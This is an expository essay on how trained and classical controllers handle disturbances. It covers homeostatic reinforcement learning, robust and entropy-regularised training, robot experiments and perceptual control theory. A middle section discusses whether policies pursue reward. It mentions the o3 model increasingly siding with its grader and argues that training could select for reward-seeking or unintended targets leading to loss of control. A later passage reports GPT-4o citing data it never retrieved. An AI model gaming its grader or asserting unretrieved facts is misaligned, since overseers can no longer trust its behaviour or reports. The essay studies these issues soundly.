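Error can remain even without a disturbance. One cause is a penalty on action, as in the room where saving fuel made 64°F better than the target of 65°F. Another is that a penalty on squared error is almost zero near the target. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) trained a simulated cruise control that settled 0.27 metres from the correct gap. With their weights, that error adds a penalty of about 0.0001 per step, or 0.065 over a run of 600 steps. The total penalty for the run was 9.24, compared with 9.12 for a numerical optimiser that left almost no error. The learner was therefore within about 1% of the best score while visibly missing the target.

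Wang and colleagues reduced the error to under a centimetre by adding a penalty on accumulated error to the reward. With this penalty, a small lasting error lowers the reward more, so training is more likely to remove it. But the policy still doesn't observe the accumulated error, so the penalty doesn't enable it to detect an unmeasured disturbance.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

An engineer can choose a reward that penalises error, but an animal has no engineer. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that the animal's body supplies the reward. If D(t) is the animal's drive, its distance from the target value, then the reward for a step is

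r(t) = D(t) − D(t + 1)

The discounted return is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once with a coefficient of −1 and once with γ, which together make −(1 − γ). Collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, maximising the return is the same as minimising the discounted sum of future drives, as long as γ is below 1 and the drive stays bounded.

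If γ is 1, the intermediate drives cancel. Three routes back to the target show the difference:

| Drive at successive steps | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 3, 6, 3, 0 | 2.13 | 3 |

If an animal did not discount future rewards, it would have no reason to prefer the direct route to one that first doubles its hunger. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount. Their theory also predicts that an animal offered one outcome that reduces its drive and another that increases it will first take the one that reduces it.

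Suppose the drive is the squared deviation and the animal is 3 units short. The reward for a meal of k units is then 9 − (3 − k)², or 6k − k². The reward reaches its maximum of 9 for a 3-unit meal, and is 0 for a 6-unit meal and −16 for an 8-unit meal. Keramati and Gutkin contrast this with older models in which the reward is proportional to the size of the meal. A reward of 6k, for example, would be 48 for the 8-unit meal and would keep rising with meal size.

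A small addition to the reward can move the target. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for each meal. They show that, with a squared drive and meals of size K, this bonus is equivalent to raising the target by T/(2K). A bonus of 4 on one-unit meals would raise the target by 2 units. In their simulation, an agent eating such food settled above its original target.

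Animals also act before any error appears. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals were given a distinctive cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature was large on the first day but shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned the same behaviour, warming itself at the cue because that reduced the later deviation. A simple feedback controller would have responded only after the temperature fell. Yoshida and colleagues add that such an agent may even increase an error temporarily if doing so reduces the total error later, much as a fever raises body temperature during an infection.

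The original theory assumed that the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its target once and then do nothing. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) let the state drift continuously, as hunger does, and found that the equivalence still holds. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal whose nutrients drained at every step. They also penalized it for effort and poor posture. With these penalties, the equivalence no longer holds exactly, since the best policy may leave the animal somewhat hungry to save effort.

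The equivalence describes what the best policy achieves in the environment where it trained, and doesn't imply that the policy has a memory. An agent that learned to replace a steady drain of one size could miss its target if its metabolism changed, just as u = −0.618x − 1 fails when the disturbance is no longer 1.

### Training on average and worst-case conditions

*Domain randomisation* trains one policy in many versions of the environment and minimises its average cost. Suppose that the machine in the worked example has an unknown strength b:

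x(t + 1) = x(t) + b u(t)

If b is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the designer has several ways to choose a gain. The costs below are totals from a starting error of 1:

| Aim | Gain | Cost if b = 1 | Cost if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest cost at b = 1 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 5.11 |
| lowest average cost | 0.40 | 1.82 | 1.20 |
| lowest worst-case cost | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie's algorithm for minimising the average takes steps small enough that the policy keeps every sampled environment stable. This requires that at least one policy can stabilise them all. If b could be 1 or −1, as with a heater that someone might have rebuilt to cool, no fixed gain would stabilise both.

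The guarantee covers only the sampled environments, not similar ones. At b = 4, which neither calculation included, the policy with the lowest average cost happens to remain stable, while the one with the lowest worst-case cost makes the error alternate between 1 and −1 forever.

The amount of data also affects which method works best. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that estimate a linear environment from data. When data are plentiful, domain randomisation with a well-chosen range of training conditions approaches the best possible cost as fast as any method can. Worst-case design does better when data are scarce, because it can stabilise an environment that the learner knows only roughly.

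Worst-case training can also target disturbances. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as a game between the policy and an adversary that chooses disturbances to lower the policy's return. Such games need a limit on the adversary, or it would always choose the largest disturbance available. In the worked example, one can charge the adversary 4d² for a disturbance of d, so that the policy minimises and the adversary maximises the total of

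x² + u² − 4d²

The Bellman equation for this game gives P = 1.758 and a gain of 0.758. It also gives a guarantee for every sequence of disturbances:

total of (x² + u²) ≤ 1.758 × (starting error)² + 4 × total of d²

Linear worst-case designs give guarantees of this form, in which the harm from disturbances is at most proportional to their total squared size. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) instead limits the average power of the adversary's disturbances, and notes that removing the adversary leaves the ordinary regulator.

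Even with this guarantee, the new policy leaves a steady-state error. Under a constant disturbance of 1, it settles at an error of 1.32 instead of 1.618. Lowering the charge towards 2d² raises the gain towards 1 and lowers the error towards 1. Below 2d², the adversary can force an unlimited score. An integrator would remove the error under a constant disturbance, but it offers no advantage in this game because the adversary can change the disturbance at every step.

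Schöbi, Lanzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions*, consider an adversary that chooses the probability distribution of the noise, within some distance of a reference distribution. Their controller minimises the worst-case cost for noise that averages zero. If the noise can have a nonzero average, as it does with a constant push, the game between controller and adversary may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone.

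Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that one exists whenever the sets of states and actions are finite. But *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that simply adjusting both players at once can fail, even in linear games. A method with guaranteed convergence uses two nested loops.

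### Rewarding randomness

Some algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, which here measures how random the policy's actions are:

objective = return + α × entropy of the actions

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, explain why an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its actions, might help it handle disturbances. Without the bonus, a policy may always push a puck along the same route and fail when a new obstacle blocks it. A policy trained with the bonus learns several routes, some of which may still be open.

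They prove that maximising the objective above is exactly equivalent to maximising the worst-case return over a set of altered rewards, none of which is too far below the original. For changes to the environment, they prove only a lower limit on the worst-case return. That result requires the reward to be positive and training to use the logarithm of the reward plus a term for the environment's own randomness.

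The set of environments covered depends on a budget, ε, which grows with the policy's entropy. In one of their examples, the altered environment shifts every next state by a constant β and has twice the original noise variance. The guarantee covers it if

β²/2 + 5.65 ≤ ε

With a budget of 10, it covers shifts of up to about 2.95, but a budget below 5.65 is too small to cover any of these altered environments.

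A guarantee that covers a constant shift doesn't ensure that the policy will cancel the shift. In the worked regulator, an entropy bonus adds random noise to the action but leaves the best gain at 0.618, because noise with an average of zero raises the expected cost by the same amount at every x. With a disturbance of 1, the error still averages 1.618. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) proves that the best gain is similarly unaffected in a regulator designed to avoid unusually high costs.

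*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) compares this bonus with one for visiting a wide variety of states. Random actions protect against reward changes that depend on what the policy does in each state, while varied states protect against changes that target the states it visits most, such as a penalty on its usual route. The paper also proves that no bonus of either kind can exactly reproduce the worst-case return over a set of changed environments. If every reward is zero, for example, changing the environment can't alter the return, but the bonus still changes the score. This is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's result, since a lower limit can hold without being exact.

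### Whether the policy pursues its reward

Suppose that training has produced u = −0.618x exactly. The frozen policy stores one number and does one multiplication. It contains no copy of x² + u² and doesn't calculate P. The same policy is also optimal for many rewards, since multiplying the reward by ten leaves the best gain unchanged. Similarly, in homeostatic reinforcement learning, rewarding an animal for each reduction in drive leads to the same best policy as penalizing it for the drive that remains. Someone who knew such a policy perfectly therefore couldn't tell which reward had produced it.

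A common training rule shows how reward can shape a policy without becoming part of it. After a run, the rule changes each parameter by

step size × return × (slope of the log-probability of the chosen action)

A high return makes the chosen action more likely in similar states. The return affects the size of this change, but it isn't an input to the policy.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any thought of reward. The trash-collecting AI in his example therefore has no learned reason to press its reward button. In Turner's view, calling reward the agent's goal confuses the process that shaped the agent with what the agent learned to do.

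The opposing case is that training can select for reward-seeking. If the AI pressed the button once by accident, the same rule would make it more likely to press the button again. A policy that understood its training and aimed for reward would also score at least as well as an equally capable policy that aimed for the intended task, and better wherever the grader made mistakes. OpenAI found that its o3 model increasingly sided with the grader during training, which fits this account. Some agents also use a learned prediction of reward to compare possible actions before choosing one, so they do represent something close to their reward. Reward-seeking could therefore still be common, even though Turner's argument shows that it isn't automatic.

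In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) question a different assumption, that training produces a model which fully satisfies its objective. They note that a leading textbook describes reinforcement learning this way. They accept that the assumption would hold with unlimited computing power, a model able to represent any function, and identical conditions in training and use. Real training meets none of these requirements, and they divide the resulting shortfall into three errors.

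The worked regulator can illustrate all of them. Suppose that the policy has the form u = −kx with k no higher than 1, that it trains without a disturbance and that it then faces a disturbance of 1. Over a long run, its cost per step is about 1 + 1/k²:

| Policy | Cost per step | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| best possible, −0.618x − 1 | 1 | – |
| best of the permitted form, −x | 2 | 1, *approximation error* |
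| best for the training conditions, −0.618x | 3.618 | 1.618, *estimation error* |
| result if training stops early, −0.5x | 5 | 1.382, *optimisation error* |

Optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of these errors can be. If training stopped at a gain of 0.8, the cost would be about 2.56, lower than that of the policy that was best for the training conditions. The total loss still can't be negative, and in practice it is almost never exactly zero.

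That conclusion doesn't establish how large the loss will be or that the policy will pursue something else. A gain of 0.62 fails to satisfy the objective exactly, but this makes no practical difference. Maier and colleagues worry most about estimation error, because many policies can behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, and some of them may pursue an unintended target. They also argue that strong optimisation could turn such gaps into a loss of control over general-purpose AI, but this argument requires further assumptions about how those systems behave.

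Turner's point would hold even if all three errors were zero, because a policy can be optimal without representing its reward. This matters when the reward changes. If the penalty per step were x² + 2u² instead of x² + u², the best gain would fall from 0.618 to 0.5. An agent that tried to keep the penalty low and knew about the change would reduce its gain. The frozen policy u = −0.618x would stay the same, because its only input is the error.

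## Experiments on trained controllers under disturbance

Researchers test trained policies by pushing the robots they control, weakening the motors, delaying actions or falsifying sensor readings. They usually run the same tests on a conventionally designed controller for comparison. Most of this work takes place in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking.

### Learned and classical controllers with the same cost

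In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) compared four reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2) with a linear-quadratic regulator with integral action (LQI). They calculated the LQI controller from the environment's equations and trained the policies by trial and error. They designed all five controllers to minimise the same weighted sum of squares of the state, the accumulated error and the action.

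In one simulation, the controller pushes on one of two masses joined by a spring and must move the other to a chosen position. In another, it steers an underwater vehicle to a chosen heading. The table gives results with measurement noise and an external disturbance. "Error" is the squared error and "effort" is the size of the action, both added up over the run. "Activity" is the total up-and-down movement of the action.

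| Controller | Spring: error | Spring: effort | Spring: activity | Vehicle: error | Vehicle: effort | Vehicle: activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 6.5 | 19.6 | 106.2 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| DDPG | 8.5 | 8.1 | 109.1 | 2.3 | 15.3 | 141.2 |
| TD3 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 43.3 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 143.8 |
| PPO | 7.5 | 8.9 | 80.7 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 142.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 86.5 | 7.6 | 25.3 | 149.9 |

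With the spring, the LQI controller tracked best but used at least twice as much effort as any learned policy. With the vehicle, TD3's error was about an eighth of LQI's, but TD3 moved the rudder almost twelve times as much. Much of that movement was a response to noise and disturbance. Without them, PPO's rudder activity was 11.1, close to LQI's 10.0.

Noise and disturbance raised every controller's squared error by only 3% to 12% in these two simulations. This small increase is weak evidence of robustness, because squared error mostly reflects the large error at the start of a run, before the disturbance arrives. Agyei and colleagues also calculated a measure that multiplies each error by the time elapsed, so that later errors count for more. On this measure, noise and disturbance raised TD3's result with the vehicle from 3.3 to 48.1, and LQI's from 31.2 to 107.3.

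The learned policies had small gain margins. With the spring, the LQI loop stayed stable until its gain rose by 21 decibels, a factor of about 11. The learned loops became unstable when their gain rose by 18% to 39%. They tolerated more delay, an extra 0.25 to 0.52 seconds compared with 0.17 for LQI. With the vehicle and with a simulated chemical reactor, LQI had the larger margins for both gain and delay.

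The paper doesn't specify whether training included the noise and disturbances used in these tests, but it says the policies were not trained for its harshest test. That test combined a much larger turn for the underwater vehicle with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, an unmodelled lag, a steady push and noise. The learned policies overshot by 20% to 58% but settled close to the target. Windup caused growing oscillations in the LQI controller, which apparently had no protection against it. The policies coped with limits that were absent from their training, but a classical controller with proper windup protection might have coped too.

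### How far integral action reduced the error

Agyei and colleagues gave each policy the accumulated error as part of its state. In every undisturbed simulation, all four learned policies then settled with a steady-state error of zero to two decimal places.

Weber and colleagues added an integrator to the policy's output and tested this controller on a simulated 120-volt power supply with a changing load. They scored each controller by the square root of its voltage error, averaged over time, so lower scores are better. Across 20 constant loads, an ordinary DDPG policy scored 0.0528, the policy with the integrator 0.0273, and a conventional proportional-integral controller 0.0276.

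The integrator cut the score by 48%. Because the score uses square roots, the voltage error fell by nearly three-quarters if all the errors shrank by the same proportion. Most of the remaining error was probably measurement noise, since the score was about the same for the proportional-integral controller, which in principle leaves no error under a constant load.

These figures describe the best of 550 policies trained by each method. In a second simulation, where policies controlled the current in an electric motor, the best policy with an integrator again beat the best one without. But the median policy with an integrator was slightly worse than the median without, because the extra stored term made training less reliable.

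Wang and colleagues tested their penalty on accumulated error in a simulated lane change as well as in cruise control. The car's distance from the centre of the lane fell from 2.3 cm to less than 0.05 cm. In both simulations, a penalty on absolute instead of squared error left even less error, but it made the car accelerate or steer more abruptly. Neither simulation included a disturbance such as a gust of wind.

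### Pushes stronger than those in training

Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025), in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, trained a policy to land a 5.5 kg flying robot that tilts its four propellers in mid-air to touch down on the wheels built around them. This is difficult because, at a tilt of 60°, full thrust only just supports the robot's weight, leaving no spare thrust to correct errors.

In training, the simulator pushed the robot once per run, for up to 0.2 seconds, with a force of at most 20% of one propeller's full thrust. It also varied how quickly the motors responded and the strength of all four propellers together. The researchers tested the robot, also in simulation, with 64 horizontal pushes of 0.6 to 8 times one propeller's full thrust.

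The policy landed gently and near its target after pushes of up to five or six times one propeller's thrust, which is 25 to 30 times the largest force in training. It failed under stronger pushes. The policy may tolerate such a wide range because it responds to the robot's position, speed and tilt, not to the push itself. An unfamiliar push can still leave the robot in states similar to those in training.

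The comparison controller used *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a short sequence of actions with a model, carries out the first part and then plans again. It recovered from some pushes that the policy could not, but it often hit the ground too fast, even after small pushes. The researchers then changed the four propellers' strengths to 80%, 90%, 85% and 110% of normal, a combination not used in the policy's training. The policy still recovered from considerable pushes, though over a smaller range, while the MPC controller failed almost every test.

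The two controllers started with different information, however. The simulator included a motor lag and a 20-millisecond delay in the readings. The policy had trained with both, but the MPC controller's model assumed that the motors responded at once. Mandralis and colleagues plan to test an MPC controller that accounts for the lag and delay, and they expect that one able to estimate motor failures would also do much better.

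The gap between learned and model-based control was wide in a study of a six-legged robot too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors*, trained a policy to walk without cameras, using simulations that varied the payload, the friction and the strength of the motors. They also rewarded it for moving like a set of example gaits. They then gave the simulated robot a sudden change of velocity once a second and increased it until the robot fell. These are the largest sideways changes that each controller survived:

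| Controller | Largest sideways change survived (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Policy trained with example gaits | 0.80 |
| Policy that learned from a better-informed "teacher" policy | 0.74 |
| Policy trained together with an estimator of the robot's own motion | 0.46 |
| Basic policy | 0.20 |
| MPC | 0.11 |

The best learned policy survived a change four times as large as the basic one did, and the basic one survived a change less than twice as large as MPC did. How a policy was trained therefore mattered more than whether the controller was learned. Training evidently included pushes, since one of the networks used in training received their force as an input. But the paper doesn't give the strength of those pushes, so it isn't clear how far the tests went beyond them.

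### Fast walkers that fall over

Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *ControlHarbor*, compared trained policies with controllers written by language models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had an hour per task to write a controller as an ordinary program, without neural networks. Some tasks required a simulated robot to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of a trained policy's return, which mostly rewards speed. The researchers then tested the successful programs on altered robots:

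| Robot and program | Return | Unchanged | Torso 20% heavier | Friction 30% lower | Motors 20% weaker | Gravity 10% stronger | 75-newton push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, highest return | 5,265 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Two-legged walker, slower program from before the study | 3,254 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Humanoid, task asked for speed | 6,315 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
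| Humanoid, task asked for speed and robustness | 6,027 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of 16 trials in which the robot stayed upright and moved forward. For the two-legged walker, the robust program scored 38% lower than the fast one. For the humanoid, the difference was only 5%, and both programs used a published walking method, SIMBICON. Speed and robustness therefore don't always conflict much. The fragile humanoid programs came from tasks that didn't require robustness. However, even when a task required both speed and robustness, only two of nine attempts succeeded.

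Policies trained only on the unchanged robots were also fragile. A one-legged hopper's policy kept it upright in 62%, 0%, 0% and 100% of trials under four changes to the robot and its surroundings. The humanoid's policy succeeded in 62.5% of trials with weaker motors, but only 5% when its readings were noisy and its actions took effect one step late. It was trained with SAC, which includes an entropy bonus of the kind Eysenbach and Levine linked to robustness, but here the bonus gave little protection against noise and delay.

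Domain randomisation, which trains a policy on randomly altered versions of a robot, helped with some robots. The walker and humanoid policies trained this way passed the robustness tests at walking pace, but the hopper's policy passed none of its tests, even after two million training steps. A humanoid policy trained with pushes, noise and delay kept walking in 95% of trials with 100-newton pushes, compared with 67.5% for the best program. No policy or program passed a test that combined those pushes with noise, delay and changes to the robot.

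The humanoid test of speed and robustness favoured the trained policy in one respect, because Wei and colleagues included only changes that the ordinary SAC policy already survived. The successful programs handled these changes too, and they also coped with weaker motors, which made the SAC policy fail.

### Memory, false readings and slipping wheels

A policy can't measure every disturbance directly, but it may be able to infer one from past readings and actions. Omi, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* by adding false signals to the readings of a simulated pendulum that a policy had to keep upright. Policies with memory outperformed a policy without it, and those that remembered their own actions as well as their readings generally did best.

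The researchers then tested how policies trained with one random wave added to the readings handled other false signals. The policies coped with two waves at once, fading waves and a constant offset, but not with random noise. Unlike random noise, these signals follow a pattern over time, so earlier readings help to predict the next one.

Omi and colleagues also simulated a rover whose two wheels slip by changing amounts, up to 50%. The policy has to keep the rover moving straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second, but it receives only the errors in speed and turning rate. The table gives the average return on the same irregular slip after three kinds of training, where 0 would be perfect:

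| Policy | Trained on this slip | Trained on regular waves of slip | Trained without slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| no memory | −2.92 | −2.94 | −5.21 |
| memory of readings | −1.78 | −2.55 | −5.29 |
| memory of readings and actions | −1.38 | −2.40 | −5.26 |
| the same, with past and present in one sequence | −1.36 | −1.70 | −5.20 |

Memory halved the penalty when the policy was trained with slip but made almost no difference when it was trained without it. A network that can store past readings must still learn to use them, and training without slip does not reward it for doing so. Regular waves were a useful substitute for the real pattern, especially for the policy in the last row.

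When the slip changed more slowly than in the main test, that policy scored −2.05 and the policy without memory scored −5.33. When it changed more quickly, they scored −1.48 and −1.73, and the other policies with memory all did worse than the one without. Average slip was also 17% with slow changes and 8% with quick ones, so the differences in scores between these conditions can't be attributed to timing alone.

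### Tests on physical robots

A physical robot is subject to disturbances even when nobody pushes it, such as air currents, sensor noise and motors that differ from their simulated versions. Agyei and colleagues transferred their controllers to a 27-gram drone, which had to rise to half a metre, then to one metre, and descend again, without being pushed. The LQI controller had the lowest squared error, at 1.60 against 1.80 to 2.30 for the learned policies, but its activity was higher, at 18.0 against 4.0 to 8.0. The learned policies took two to four times as long to rise as they had in simulation, while the LQI controller took only 30% longer. All five controllers settled at the right height. Agyei and colleagues conclude that the learned policies were not significantly better than simple feedback.

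Mandralis and colleagues landed their transforming robot with both controllers, also without pushes. In the landings they describe, the policy touched down at 0.5 metres per second and the MPC controller at 1.0, but the policy rolled from side to side more. The policy worked on the real robot only after training included the motor lag and the delay in the readings, while the MPC controller worked without information about either. So although the policy had a wide safety range in simulation, it depended strongly on the simulator's timing.

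Liu and colleagues tested the six-legged robot in tougher conditions. It climbed and descended real stairs with steps of up to 20 cm, walked on slopes of up to 30°, and crossed a flower bed and about 46 metres of uneven grass, with ten trials for each controller. Their policy coped with all the stairs and slopes and did better than the other controllers outdoors, even though the simulations had not included soft grass. With so few trials, however, even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level.

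### Language models in the control loop

A language model can also act as the controller, receiving each measurement as text and replying with an action. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had not been trained for this task, to a small physical greenhouse with a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. The model chose the heater and fan settings from a prompt that gave the current, outside and target temperatures.

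GPT-4o followed a changing target reasonably well on its own. Some versions could also look up records of earlier experiments or try actions in a predictive model. This changed how they used the heater but didn't always reduce the error, and some of the versions with a predictive model kept oscillating near the target. When prompted to use the fan as little as possible, the model used it less, but some versions then tracked a falling target less closely because the fan was the main means of cooling.

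In one case the greenhouse was at 28.4°C, the target was 31°C and the search for past records failed. GPT-4o set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, citing historical data it had not retrieved. If the fan moved its rated 68 cubic metres of air per hour, with the outside air at 22.6°C, it would have removed about 130 watts of heat while the heater supplied 75 watts, so the greenhouse would have cooled. A fixed rule such as a thermostat's can't make this mistake, because it always responds to the same reading in the same way.

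Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with four smaller models on a similar heated box. Every minute for about six hours, each model received the temperatures and chose a heater and fan setting. The models with 1 to 7 billion parameters often got the effects of the heater and fan wrong. GPT-4o and Qwen-3, which has 14 billion parameters, tracked the temperature accurately. Their control was smoother and used less energy when they could test plans for the next ten minutes in a physics-based simulator.

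These experiments used old models, including GPT-4o from 2024. Wei and colleagues cite much faster recent progress on RoboDojo, a set of robot manipulation tasks in which a language model chooses the robot's movements. Average success in simulation rose from 27.6% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 64.9% with Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. In such systems, though, separate software usually handles the fast feedback that keeps each joint on course. The greenhouse results are evidence that a language model can regulate a slow process without special training, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably current models would do it.

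### Tuning effort and the choice of measure

A controller's performance also depends on how much effort went into tuning it. Weber and colleagues tried more than 12,000 combinations of training settings before training their 550 policies by each method, and they tuned the proportional-integral (PI) controller in 100 rounds. The best policy reacted better to sudden changes in load, but over a ten-second test it scored only 3% better than the PI controller. Someone choosing between the two would want to know how a typical policy performs, and whether the PI controller would have matched the best policy with more tuning.

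ControlHarbor had the opposite imbalance, because Wei and colleagues judged the trained controllers by one policy from one training run in each case, while the programs had several attempts at each task. However, the policies learned from millions of simulated steps, and the language models usually tested their programs in only a few hundred runs.

The ranking of controllers can also depend on the measure. On the underwater vehicle, TD3 has the lowest squared error and would suit an engineer worried about collisions, while LQI moves the rudder least and would suit one worried about wear. A single combined score hides this choice in its weights, as does a reward. Agyei and colleagues gave all five controllers the same weights, which makes the comparison more even, but different weights could have produced a policy that moves the rudder less or a faster LQI controller.

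### From tested conditions to untested ones

Successful trials put an upper bound on a controller's likely failure rate under the same conditions. Wei and colleagues calculate that if a controller passes all of 40 random trials, its failure rate is at most 7.2%, with 95% confidence. If it passes five out of five, the rate could still be as high as 45%. The number of trials mattered in practice, because in 42 of the 115 unsuccessful attempts at their tasks, the program succeeded in at least 90% of the practice trials but then failed the larger test.

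That calculation covers only conditions drawn in the same way as the trials, so it can't locate the edge of the basin of attraction. Mandralis and colleagues came closest by increasing the push until the robot failed, but they varied only the strength and direction of a horizontal push. Their robot's state consists of 18 numbers, including its height, speed, tilt and motor speeds. A push that is harmless in level flight might cause a crash if the robot is already spinning.

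A controller that passes separate disturbance tests may still fail when the disturbances are combined. One of the humanoid programs in ControlHarbor survived 97% of trials with pushes, but only 82.5% once noise and delay were added. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten kinds of disturbance at five strengths each produce almost ten million combinations.

These tests also show little about what a policy would pursue in other circumstances. The landing policy returned to its landing point after many different pushes, but so would a policy that steered by another feature that always coincided with that point in training, as redness did with doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Only a test that separates the feature from the landing point could show which one the policy follows.

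## Inferring a system's target from how it responds to disturbance

Psychologists also have to tell apart targets that usually coincide, because one movement by a person or animal can serve many purposes. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) disturbed several things to find out which of them a person protected. Powers founded perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as feedback control.

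### The test for the controlled variable

The *test for the controlled variable* has five steps:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Apply a disturbance that should move that variable.
3. Predict how far the variable would move if the system did nothing to oppose the disturbance.
4. Compare the prediction with what happens. If the variable moves much less than predicted, the system may be controlling it.
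5. Rule out rival variables. Look for disturbances that move one candidate but not another, and check that the system can sense the variable.

Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, illustrates the test with a beaver, which might build its dam to silence the sound of running water. An experimenter could play that sound through a loudspeaker near the beaver. The beaver might well be controlling the noise if it piled material around the loudspeaker until the noise faded, but not if the noise just got louder. When Marken wrote, nobody had systematically tried this with beavers.

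The prediction in step 3 has to allow for anything else that resists the disturbance. In a house with a jammed gas valve, sunlight might warm a room by 5 degrees before heat leaks out as fast as it comes in. An experimenter who forgot about the leak would expect the temperature to keep rising and wrongly credit the furnace with stopping the rise.

Step 5 matters because the variables a system might be controlling often change together. Suppose someone puts an electric heater next to a thermostat and the furnace switches off. Marken points out that a device controlling humidity could respond the same way, since warming air lowers its relative humidity. Running a humidifier would show which variable is being controlled. A temperature controller would hold the temperature steady and let the humidity rise, while a humidity controller would run the furnace to dry the air, which would warm the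 room.

For a numerical example, suppose that a person moves a handle to hold a cursor still on a screen while a computer adds a hidden disturbance:

cursor position = handle position + disturbance

Over one minute, the handle's position has a variance (average squared deviation from the mean) of 95, and the disturbance has a variance of 100. If the two were independent, their variances would add, and the cursor's variance would be 195. If the observed variance is 5, the ratio of expected to observed variance is 39, which is strong evidence that the person is controlling the cursor.

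Powers calculated the expected variance in this way. *Nature of Control* (Marken, 2014), an online tracking demonstration, instead uses the variance the cursor would have had if the person had done nothing. In the example that variance is 100, so the ratio is 20. Either ratio can reveal control when the experimenter doesn't know the target value. Someone who holds the cursor an inch to the right of a mark has a large error relative to the mark, but the ratio is still high because the cursor hardly moves.

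### Tracking experiments with people

Powers reported six experiments of this kind. A practised subject held a control stick and watched a cursor that moved only up and down. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position to the sum of the stick's position and a slowly changing random disturbance, which the subject could detect only through its effect on the cursor.

Subjects who tried to keep the cursor at the centre typically held it to within about 2% of full scale, and they did just as well at a height they chose themselves. Powers also asked them to move the cursor up and down in a slow rhythm. The stick moved in the same rhythm when there was no disturbance. When a disturbance was added, the cursor kept its rhythm but the stick moved irregularly, so an observer who watched only the subject's hand would have missed the pattern the subject was producing.

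In another experiment, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all of them, two in one direction and two in the other. Subjects chose one cursor to hold steady, and comparing the variances identified which one. When Powers covered that cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others had no effect. Subjects could also control less obvious variables, such as the difference in height between two cursors or the alignment of three. Powers counted at least 16 possibilities, only one of which a subject could control at a time with the stick.

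Surprisingly, the stick's position in these experiments typically had a correlation above 0.99 in absolute value with the disturbance, which the subject couldn't see, but below 0.1 with the controlled cursor, which the subject could see. The numerical example has the same pattern. For the cursor's variance to be 5, the handle's correlation must be about −0.97 with the disturbance and exactly 0 with the cursor.

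Marken describes this as a paradox, because the cursor is the only possible cause of the subject's movements and yet appears not to cause them. When Marken gave subjects the same disturbance on two runs, their hand movements were nearly identical, but the cursor's movements were not.

The paradox disappears if the subject responds to accumulated error, as Powers's data suggested. The stick's speed then depends on the current error, and its position depends on all the errors so far. A stick that wanders around a fixed level passes through each position as often on the way up as on the way down, so its position is uncorrelated with its speed and with the error that sets its speed, even though the error can cause every movement. In Marken's repeated runs, the remaining cursor movements were small and may have come largely from random tremor, which would differ between runs.

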